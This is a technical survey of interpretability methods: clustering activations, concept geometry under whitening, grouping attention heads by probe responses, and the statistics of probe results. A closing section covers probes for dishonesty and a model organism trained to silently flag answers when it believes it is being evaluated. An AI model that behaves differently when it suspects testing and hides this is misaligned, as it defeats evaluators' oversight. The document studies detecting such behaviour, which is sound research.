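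They also found a weaker distracting effect than Farquhar and colleagues had. When the prompts included Alice's explicit opinion, most of the original CCS probes for Mistral-7B fell to chance on sentiment, but only a few learned her opinion. The result with her implied opinion did not replicate in any of the three models they tried, and the original method stayed accurate in all three. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts.

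The method's main weakness is its assumption that the average of each pair contains no information about the answer. For film reviews this is doubtful, since both texts contain the review and the average includes q·z. If z were longer than w, the averages would cluster by sentiment. Normalising each cluster would then remove 2q·t, the signal the researcher wanted, and keep the distractor. The comment in *Discussion* argues more generally that it is hard to remove the distractor by normalising without also breaking the intended use.

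Later tests used distractors that occur naturally. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested prompting and probing methods on Llama 3.1 models. Every method lost accuracy when a prominent feature, such as agreement with the user, varied independently of correctness, but an inconspicuous feature, such as the tense of a sentence, did little harm. On a set of political claims, most methods found the speaker's political leaning, even though the prompt was about factual accuracy. Combining several principal components avoided this error on the political claims but not on a set of toxic comments.

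In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions. Some unsupervised methods learned to separate maths from politics, much as BERT's activations had separated by corpus. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the correct labels.

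### Shapes that come from the plot

A plot of 4,096-dimensional activations has to discard almost all the dimensions, and the method that does this can add structure of its own.

t-SNE places points on a plane so that close neighbours in the full space stay close. It gives each point its own distance scale so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. Dense and sparse groups therefore come out at similar sizes, and the distances between groups on the plane mean little. At low perplexity, t-SNE can break a single Gaussian cloud into clumps, because it preserves chance groupings of a few points. UMAP calls for the same caution, because it links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and also rescales distances locally. Neither map is a good input for a clustering algorithm, which would treat gaps introduced by the mapping as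 structure in the data.

PCA only projects the points, so it cannot tear a cloud apart in this way. But it can turn a path with no structure into a smooth curve. In a language model, each layer adds a vector to the running activation. Suppose these additions were independent random vectors of similar size, so that a token's activation took a random walk through a high-dimensional space. If x is the fraction of the layers completed, the first two principal components of a long walk follow

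cos(πx) and cos(2πx)

up to scale and sign. Since cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, the points lie on a parabola. The two components hold about 61% and 15% of the variance, so the plot appears to capture most of what happens. A researcher might conclude that the model changes from one task to another halfway through, where the curve turns, but a random walk turns there too.

### Whitening and the geometry of concepts

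Whitening transforms data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It is central to a dispute about whether language models arrange concepts in regular shapes.

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the vectors that a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next token. They whitened these output vectors and estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from the words that belong to it, taking the lists from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions, they reported two regularities:

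- The vector for a broad concept, such as animal, is perpendicular to the step from it to a narrower one, such as mammal.
- The vectors for sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form the corners of a simplex, the family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, repeated the analysis with categories of random, unrelated objects. The plots still showed right angles and simplices, as did plots of the output vectors of an untrained model. The critique attributes these patterns to whitening and high dimension. Whitening makes the vectors closer to perpendicular, and random vectors in many dimensions are already nearly perpendicular.

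Simple arithmetic shows how the right angle can arise from any word list. Take six words whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, such as dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist and diamond. Let the parent concept's vector P be the average of all six, and the child's vector C the average of the first three. Then

C·P = 3 · (1/3) · (1/6) = 1/6 and P·P = 6 · (1/6)² = 1/6

so (C − P)·P = 0. The step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, only because the child's words are a subset of the parent's. (The critique makes a similar argument with letters of the alphabet, but it adds the vectors instead of averaging them, and for sums this relation fails.)

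The paper's first author, Park, agreed in a reply that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper adds several. One replaces each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosine moves far from zero. This fairly answers part of the critique. If C and P are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between C − P and P is −0.71, so high dimension alone doesn't produce the reported right angle.

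A second baseline shuffles the output vectors among the words, which breaks the link between vectors and meanings but leaves the word lists unchanged. The right angle remained, as the arithmetic predicts. The researchers then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's words were no longer a subset of the parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine fell to around −0.2. The same arithmetic predicts −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.16 if it has four times as many. With the real vectors, the cosine stayed near zero.

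Words left out of the estimate provide further support. They scored near 1 with the real vectors and near 0 with the shuffled ones, on a scale where 1 means that a word has the concept and 0 means that it does not. The words in a WordNet category therefore share a direction, and overlap between lists cannot explain this. A large shared component would also keep the cosine near zero when parent and child are estimated from different words.

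The simplices have weaker support. Park replied that the paper's contribution is a definition of concept vectors that have a length, from which such shapes follow, but offered no new control for the shapes themselves. A reader commenting on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the plot with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary. The simplices appeared again, but their corners lay closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The vectors of unrelated words largely cancel when averaged, so the distance from the centre may be informative even though the shape is not.

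Park and colleagues found that the right angles disappeared when the vectors were centred but not whitened. There are theoretical reasons to prefer the whitened space, but when *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used the directions that whitening provides to carry concepts from one language to another, they brought no measurable improvement over randomised directions with a matched spectrum. The test covered 17 models and four language pairs.

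### Checks in order

A researcher who has found clusters can start with the easiest check, testing them on new data. The researcher records activations on new inputs and plots them using the original direction or cluster boundaries, without refitting either. This detects a direction that was fitted to noise, but it doesn't detect a boundary that splits a continuous cloud of activations, or clusters caused by a distractor that the new inputs also contain.

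Resampling tests whether the grouping is stable. The researcher repeats the clustering on many random subsets of the inputs and counts how often inputs grouped together in one run are grouped together in another. A round cloud of activations can be split equally well in many directions, so its groups change from run to run. But a single long cloud tends to split across its longest axis every time, so stable groups can still be artefacts.

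The researcher can test whether one cloud could have produced the result by drawing artificial datasets from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations. The researcher then runs the whole analysis on each dataset, including any whitening, dimension reduction and choice of the number of clusters. In the one-dimensional example, t has a standard deviation of only about 1 across the artificial datasets, so a t of 30 is strong evidence against a single Gaussian. It is weaker evidence for two clusters, since a single skewed cloud isn't Gaussian either. The covariance is also hard to estimate when there are fewer activations than dimensions.

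Some tests allow for the clustering step directly. Selective inference computes the p-value only among datasets that would have produced the same clusters. Another approach makes two noisy copies of each value x. The researcher draws random noise e with the same variance as x and forms x + e and x − e. Their covariance is

Var(x) − Var(e) = 0

For Gaussian data, zero covariance means the copies are independent, so the researcher can cluster on one copy and run an ordinary t-test on the other. For the single cloud cut at zero, the expected t falls from 19 to 0. For the two real clusters at −2 and 2, with noise matched to the variance within each cluster, the expected t is still about 13. If the noise is too small, the copies remain correlated and the test again gives falsely significant results. With thousands of dimensions, the noise has to match the whole covariance matrix.

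None of these tests can show whether a gap exists only because the inputs leave out the middle. The IMDb dataset, for example, leaves out reviews with five or six stars out of ten, so the activations could form two clusters even if the model represents sentiment as a smooth scale. The researcher therefore needs to add inputs that should fall between the clusters, in this case the missing reviews. If their activations fill the gap, the two clusters reflect the selection of reviews. If they join one cluster or the other, the model may be dividing the reviews more sharply than the ratings do. A third cluster, off to one side, would suggest that the new reviews differ in some other way, such as length or style, and the researcher would have to match the old and new reviews on that feature before drawing a conclusion.

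## Grouping model components by their responses to a probe suite

Researchers also cluster a model's components, such as neurons, attention heads or layers, by comparing their response profiles across a probe suite. These profiles are the columns of a response matrix that has a row for each probe.

The tests for clusters of activations apply here too, but they don't address how the groups depend on the mix of probes. The distance between two profiles is a sum over the probes, so changing the mix can move a component from one group to another even if the model stays the same.

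### How the mix of probes changes the groups

Suppose a suite tests two factors, f and g. Component A responds to f only, component B to both, and component C to g only. Each component scores 1 on a probe it responds to and 0 otherwise. A and B differ only on the probes for g, so the squared distance between them is the number of those probes. Likewise, the squared distance between B and C is the number of probes for f.

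| Probes for f | Probes for g | Squared distance, A to B | Squared distance, B to C | B joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | A |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | C |

Cosine similarity has the same problem. With nine probes for f and one for g, the cosine is 0.95 between A and B and 0.32 between B and C. A researcher who groups B with A on this basis is therefore mostly describing which probes the suite contains, much as a neuron's label can depend on the image collection.

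### What poor probes do

Near-duplicate probes give one factor extra weight. The nine probes for f might be nine collections of computer code to which each component responds in much the same way, in which case they provide little more information than one. To group the attention heads of a small language model, Baker and colleagues used two collections of GitHub code and three of biomedical text. If each head responds similarly to all three biomedical collections, a difference between two heads on such text counts three times.

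Insensitive probes make different components look alike. If no component responds measurably to the probes for g, A and B have the same profile. The choice of which response to measure also matters. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) followed a model as it learned to predict colliding particles. A response measured on the attention heads changed sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions, while the same response measured on the whole model stayed flat.

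Noisy probes hide real groups, especially after rescaling. Researchers often rescale each probe's responses to have variance 1 across components, so that probes with large responses don't dominate. A probe that measures pure noise then adds 2 on average to the squared distance between any two components, because the difference between their responses has variance 1 + 1 = 2.

For example, suppose two groups of components respond +1 and −1 to each of two good probes. The squared distance is 0 within a group and 8 between groups. Adding 20 noise probes raises these averages to 40 and 48, and individual distances vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 13. Many components will now be closer to members of the other group than to members of their own. Measuring every probe twice helps identify the noisy ones, because the differences they show between components won't reproduce.

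Leaving the responses unscaled can also mislead, because a few large values can dominate the comparison. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) compared how much three attention heads and one later site contributed to a model's answers in two tasks. The later site made up at least 97.8% of the squared length of each profile of contributions, so the overall similarity between profiles depends very little on the heads.

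A probe suite groups together components that differ only in how they respond to a factor the suite doesn't vary. That factor can be the task rather than the topic. Mohapatra and Bassett gave two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, prompts that listed the same facts about a small network of arrows and asked about one fact. They then edited an early activation to make the model answer about a different fact, leaving the written prompt unchanged. After the edit, the same heads responded to different facts. A head's profile from a suite with only one task may therefore not hold for other tasks.

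### Susceptibilities: responses to a shift in the data

To measure how a component responds to a shift in the data, Baker and colleagues use a quantity from statistical physics called a susceptibility. If q is the original distribution of text and q′ a distribution of computer code, the shifted distribution is

q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

where h is a small number. The method considers many possible settings of the model's weights near the trained ones, and treats settings with a lower loss (prediction error) as more probable. For a component C, let φ be the rise in loss when only C's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, up to a constant factor. It equals

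χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on code minus the loss on the original text. The formula uses only the original distribution of weights, so the researcher doesn't need to retrain the model on shifted data. To estimate χ for one head, the researcher

1. repeatedly changes the head's weights by small steps that combine a move towards lower loss, a pull back towards the trained weights and random noise (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD)
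2. records φ and ΔL at many of the resulting settings
3. computes their covariance and reverses the sign.

If four settings give φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and ΔL = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the covariance is 0.0125 and χ is −0.0125. Here, changes that damage the head's general performance damage its performance on code even more, which suggests that the head helps to predict code. A positive χ would suggest that the head hinders predicting code.

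A susceptibility doesn't predict what further training would do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility averages over sampled weights near the current ones, whereas continued training follows its own path. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody understands well how the sampling settings affect the estimates.

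Susceptibilities show that a probe can be insensitive even when components respond strongly to its parts. Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, makes up about 18% of the Pile, the public text collection that was the source of the model's training data. Shifting the data towards Common Crawl therefore changes little, and Baker and colleagues found that this shift barely distinguished the heads. One head's positive responses to individual tokens totalled about 128,000 and its negative responses about −130,000, so they almost cancelled. On GitHub code, the totals were about 172,000 and −145,000, which left a net response of about 27,000.

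A probe's name can also mislead. One head stood out from the others on the GitHub corpus partly because it responded unusually strongly to spaces, which are common in code. A researcher who saw only the corpus-level result might have called it a code head.

### The response matrix of a small model

The model in this study has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads. Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each text collection, measured each head's susceptibility to each token, and applied PCA to each layer separately.

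The first principal component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and it was nearly the same for every head. Baker and colleagues link this component to word segmentation because the heads' shared response differed between the starts and ends of words.

Part of this shared response may instead come from the estimator. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The researchers computed the average of ΔL in the second part while all the model's weights varied, but everything else while only one head's weights varied. This adds an extra term to each susceptibility:

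(average φ) × (average ΔL when all weights vary − average ΔL when one head varies)

If changing one head affects the loss on a token much less than changing the whole model does, the second bracket is almost the same for every head. The term would then give the heads a common pattern even if they had nothing else in common.

The second component is more informative. It explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. This circuit continues repeated sequences. For example, if "Prior Art" appeared earlier in a patent, the circuit helps to predict "Art" after the next "Prior". Earlier work had identified the circuit's heads, so the result is a successful positive control. It also held in three more models trained from different random seeds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

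The grouping changed in a second analysis, in which Baker and colleagues used whole text collections as probes instead of individual tokens and included measurements from throughout training. The second component mainly separated one first-layer head from six second-layer heads outside the circuit. The two induction heads stood out on the third component, at the opposite end from another head in the same circuit. Baker and colleagues think the two analyses broadly agree, since both distinguish the induction heads from the other second-layer heads. But the second analysis alone would not have revealed the circuit as one group.

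### Clusters of tokens are not clusters of components

The response matrix can also be used to group the inputs. *Towards Spectroscopy* took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and measured how 32 components of Pythia-14M responded to each token, so each token had 32 responses. The researchers subtracted each token's average response across components, which removed most of the shared pattern, and then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours.

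They then searched for sets of tokens with low conductance, meaning that few of a set's links lead outside it. Starting from a random token, the algorithm explored the surrounding network and chose the best-separated set it found. It rejected sets of fewer than 20 tokens. If the set covered more than 99% of the tokens explored, the algorithm treated them as part of the dense main body and left them unassigned. This produced 510 clusters with an average size of 976, so roughly 500,000 of the 780,000 tokens belonged to a cluster.

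Many clusters reflect a token's role as well as its identity. Asterisks that mean multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme covering more than 90% of their tokens.

The study divided Pythia-14M into 32 components, and each of the 510 clusters is a group of tokens that these components respond to in similar ways. The clusters don't show which components work together or that the model has 510 functional parts. Their number also depends on the method. The same procedure found between 241 and 358 clusters in five larger Pythia models, perhaps because sampling and distances become noisier with more weights and components.

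When researchers group inputs by how components respond to them, the groups depend on which components they include, just as groups of components depend on the choice of probes. *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) grouped 22 tasks by how strongly each attention head responded to them in nine models. Including neurons as well as attention heads made the groups less distinct in eight of the nine.

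*Towards Spectroscopy* includes a baseline that replaces the loss-guided sampling of weights with random noise around the trained weights. The baseline's 288 clusters were smaller and less varied in their tokens than the clusters from loss-guided sampling, and the baseline failed to separate opening from closing quotation marks. Loss-guided sampling therefore adds information. But the baseline still uses the trained model, so it can't show how many of the clusters result from training. Running the same analysis on a network with random weights would test that.

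### What a 50% match supports

The study also compared its clusters with sparse autoencoder features and found a match for 259 of the 510 (51%). A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the cluster's tokens, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of up to 30 examples. Almost all the matching features were active in less than 5% of examples from other, randomly chosen clusters.

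The researchers conclude that both methods recover similar structure. The match shows that many clusters are not just accidents of the clustering algorithm, especially since the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M. However, both Pythia models were trained on the Pile, and many patterns are visible in the text itself. A feature that only detects dollar signs would match a cluster of dollar signs and would rarely be active in random clusters of other tokens. Such a match is evidence that both methods are sensitive to dollar signs, but not that they found the same mechanism.

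A better baseline would apply the same matching rule to groups made from text alone, such as all the dollar signs in scientific papers. If half of those groups also had a match, the 51% would be weak evidence about the model's internal structure. Matches that separate two uses of one token would be stronger evidence. For example, a feature might be active on asterisks that mean multiplication but not on asterisks that mark italics.

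The unmatched clusters aren't necessarily false either. The researchers assign each token to at most one cluster, while several autoencoder features are usually active on a token at once. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the match rate.

### Checking a grouping

Dropping probes tests how much a grouping depends on the suite, but dropping them one at a time can miss this dependence. With nine probes for f and one for g, removing any one probe for f leaves B grouped with A, but removing all nine groups B with C. Researchers should drop whole families of related probes, or weight each family equally. In the example, dividing each squared difference by the number of probes in its family makes B equally far from A and C in all three mixes.

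Repeating the analysis with an independent suite is a harder test. The researcher can count the pairs of components that fall in the same group under both suites and compare that count with the number expected by chance. The researcher can't compare the profiles directly because they describe responses to different probes.

The second suite should not simply encode the conclusions of the first. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clustered attention heads in two protein language models and found three groups that closely matched distinctions the researchers had made by inspection. But the clustering used scores for relative position and amino-acid bias, the behaviours that define two of the groups. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence that the heads differ on these scores than that these were the right scores to choose.

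A suite can also include meaningless input. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) used noise as the input for one of its 11 tasks. If heads form the same groups on noise as on ordinary text, the groups probably reflect fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous position, rather than a response to meaning.

Components of known function can serve as positive controls, as the induction circuit did for Baker and colleagues, but the known functions need checking too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. The head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples from the Pile, so a clustering method that left it out of the previous-token group might be right.

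Even if a group of components is stable, its members may not share a function. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) sorts 20 heads into groups of seven, nine and four, and cautions that the groups' names describe attention profiles, not established functions. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), all eight heads of a model's first layer ranked among the 23 most responsive of 144 components. To measure what the eight heads contributed as a group, the researchers then replaced all their outputs with averages at once, which reduced the effect under study by 3.9% on synthetic data and 12.8% on natural text.

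Finally, the method should allow a component to stay unassigned. With five probes for each factor, B lies exactly between A and C, so an algorithm that has to assign it to a group will choose arbitrarily. A similar problem arose in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, where one of the 22 tasks, a test of common-sense questions, was grouped with seven different sets of tasks across the nine models. Two sets of science questions, by contrast, stayed together in all nine.

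## Measuring what a probe can miss

Most of the checks so far guard against false positives, but a study can also miss real structure. A probe that scores near chance is therefore evidence that a property is absent only if the study would probably have detected the property if it were present.

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't represent some property, and a probing study then finds nothing. If the study detects the property 90% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it is absent, the probability that the model represents it falls from 50% to about 10%. If the study detects it only 20% of the time when it is present, with the same false positive rate, the probability falls only to about 46%, so the null result is very weak evidence that the property is absent.

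Absence is one of five common explanations for a null result, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The property is absent | Confirm that the input contains the information, then rule out the other four |
| The model encodes it nonlinearly | Fit a probe with a hidden layer, and control for memorisation |
| The signal is too weak for the sample | Calculate the smallest effect the study could detect |
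| It is at another layer or token | Search layers and positions, and correct for the search |
| The labels are wrong | Relabel a sample by hand |

A property may be absent from the activations because the input doesn't reveal it. *How High Is 0.6?* compares a probe's score with a floor set by simple inputs and a ceiling, the best score that any method could reach from the full input. In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of several studies, which requires estimating how much the true effects differ between studies. A probe for the studies' total precision explained 64% of the variance on familiar data and 40% on shifted data. But the ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, while the floor rose from 1% to 9%. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the shifted data, so its lower score doesn't indicate a worse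 representation. The ceiling can be calculated exactly for this task, but researchers have to estimate it for ordinary text, and an estimate that is too low makes the probe look better than it is.

Wrong labels pull a good score towards chance. If a fraction e of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong at random, a probe with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − 2e)·(A − 0.5)

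With 20% of the labels wrong, even a perfect probe scores only 0.8.

### Exclusive-or and the Othello board

The four-point example used earlier to compare simple and strong probes is an exclusive-or problem. The property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so neither coordinate predicts it alone. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the two present points scores of w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the two absent points scores of w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Each class's scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. The best logistic regression fit gives every point a probability of 0.5.

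A two-layer probe needs only two hidden units to solve the problem. For a point (x, y), one unit computes max(0, x + y) and the other computes max(0, −x − y). Their sum is 2 at both present points and 0 at both absent ones.

Something similar happened with a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had seen only sequences of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that nonlinear probes could read the colour of each square's disc from its activations, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed each square's label from black, white or empty to belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent, or empty.

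| Method | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the commonest state of each square at each move | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

In Othello, black discs belong to the current player on odd moves and to the opponent on even ones. A disc's colour is therefore an exclusive-or of its owner and the turn, which a linear probe can't compute from those two facts. Researchers who used colour labels were probing for a property derived from ownership, which the model represents linearly. When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, it is worth trying a different definition of the property.

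A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on where in the model it reads activations. In the same model, Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to tell empty squares from occupied ones. It was 76.8% accurate just before the first set of attention heads and 98.9% just after it, because those heads carry information about earlier moves to the current position.

A stronger probe sometimes does no better than a linear one. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small models trained on sequence tasks, a linear probe scored 0.560 in one case and a probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525. This makes a nonlinear code less likely, but a larger probe or more training data might still reveal one.

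### Simple features can hide complex ones

A model can compute two properties equally well but represent one much more weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to match the value of a single input. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which extends exclusive-or to four inputs. The network performed both tasks perfectly on held-out lists.

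*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, reports that in the last layer before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in activations and the hard one about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. A researcher with only this plot would have concluded that the network did something very simple.

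The network did use the hard feature, although it was faint. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer on the hard task, without changing its answer on the easy one, by moving the activations along the hard feature's direction.

The researchers traced the imbalance between easy and hard features to two causes. First, networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Second, there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A network can compute an exclusive-or as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these leave different patterns in the activations. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it.

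The bias is not universal. ResNets, a type of image classifier, represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. The experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, although the 2025 paper cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

The bias mostly affects methods that treat variance as importance, such as PCA and clustering. A linear probe trained on enough labelled examples could read both features here, because the network's final layer reads them linearly. But a feature with a tenth of the variance moves the activations about a third as far, so with the same noise, a difference-of-means probe needs about ten times as many examples to estimate its direction equally well. A researcher who finds sentiment with 100 examples can't assume that 100 are enough to find a subtler property.

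### How much a small sample can hide

If a probe is only guessing, its measured AUROC still varies around 0.5 from one test set to another. With n examples in each class, the standard error is

√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

For n = 50, the standard error is 0.058 and 95% of probes that perform at chance will score between 0.39 and 0.61, so a score of 0.60 is consistent with chance. For n = 500, the standard error is 0.018 and the range narrows to 0.46 to 0.54, so the same score would be strong evidence of a signal.

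Small samples also make real signals easy to miss. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.60, tested on 50 examples per class, has only about a 40% chance of scoring above 0.61, which is roughly the threshold for significance, so most such studies would report no significant result. Reporting a confidence interval is more useful than saying the probe performed at chance, because the interval shows which effect sizes the study has ruled out.

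With m examples in one class and n in the other, the standard error becomes √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)). The rarer class limits the precision. With 30 positives, increasing the negatives from 30 to 1,000 lowers the standard error from 0.075 to 0.054, and no number of negatives can bring it below 0.053.

### Rare events

Good error rates can also be misleading when a property is rare, as with the Anthropic probe's false alarms. If one input in 1,000 has the property, a probe with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones on 100,000 inputs, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

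The specificity would have to be about 99.9% for half the alarms to be right, and confirming this takes a large test set. A probe that wrongly flags one harmless input in 1,000 will usually raise no false alarms on 500 harmless inputs. A researcher must see no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless inputs to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below one in 1,000.

Sensitivity is harder to establish because real cases are scarce. If a probe catches all ten known cases, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% takes 59 cases without a miss. If one input in 1,000 is a real case, a random sample would need about 59,000 inputs to contain that many.

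A developer may have only a few positive examples, even for training. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested probes trained on one to ten positive examples. The two tasks were to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty.

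With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. This may be because the error in a difference of means has a variance proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to 0.2, the same as with ten of each. With 100 positives, the variance is already small, so halving it makes little difference.

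They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives with these generated emails helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Using generated emails to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse on average, perhaps because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

These encouraging results came from tests that were easier than searching for a rare kind of misconduct would be. Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for current models. They also kept only examples that the model answered correctly. The training and main test examples came from the same dataset, whereas the first few incidents a developer catches may all be of one kind. On text-message spam, a different kind of data, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 for the smallest training sets, and the share of spam caught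 at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 3 percentage points.

### Positive controls and planted signals

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) measures whether language models can report changes to their own activations. It uses two positive controls. The first is a linear probe that checks whether each change leaves a readable trace. The main analysis excludes sites where the probe finds no trace, because a model's failure to report a change there would be uninformative. The second is a model trained to report such changes, which tests whether the scoring procedure can detect successful reports.

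A single control with a strong signal shows only that the method can work. To find out how weak a signal it can detect, a researcher can plant signals of graded strength. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, does this with artificial brain responses of the form

y = βx + ε

where x is the planted feature, β its strength and ε random noise. Repeating the analysis many times at each β gives the probability of detection at that strength.

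To apply the same method to a probe, the researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations of a random half of the inputs, labels that half positive, and runs the full analysis. The table shows approximate detection rates for a fixed linear probe at different signal strengths. Strength is the distance between the two classes' average probe scores, in standard deviations. A signal counts as detected if the probe's AUROC is above the range expected from guessing.

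| Planted strength | True AUROC | Detected with 50 per class | Detected with 500 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 16% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 0.61 | 48% | Over 99% |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 82% | Over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 97% | Over 99% |

If a study with 50 examples per class finds nothing, it has probably ruled out a signal of strength 0.8 but not one of 0.4. Detection rates are lower in practice because the probe must also learn its direction from data. A planted signal is linear, correctly labelled and in a known place, so it tests only whether a signal of that kind is too weak to detect. To test other explanations for a null result, a researcher needs a model with a realistic version of the property.

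### A model trained to mark evaluations

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model to study this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They cite a UK AI Security Institute comparison in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned them spontaneously less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

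The researchers trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 artificial documents about a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed remarks about evaluation in the model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. With a system prompt identifying it as one of the fictional models, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU exam questions and 14.8% of its answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' prompts. When a statement that it was not being evaluated was added to the system prompt, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

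They then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared, using ten linear probes and two other families of methods. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation. The researchers built all the methods on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the marker meant.

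The table gives AUROCs at the position just before the model starts reasoning, the strongest of the 11 positions tested. The "remarks" probe, the best of the ten probes at that position, is derived from the original model's comments about being tested. The "prompt pairs" probe is derived from 16 pairs of statements that the model is talking to a user or to an evaluator. The last two columns show the best version of each method.

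| Test prompts | Remarks probe | Prompt-pairs probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test cues) | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

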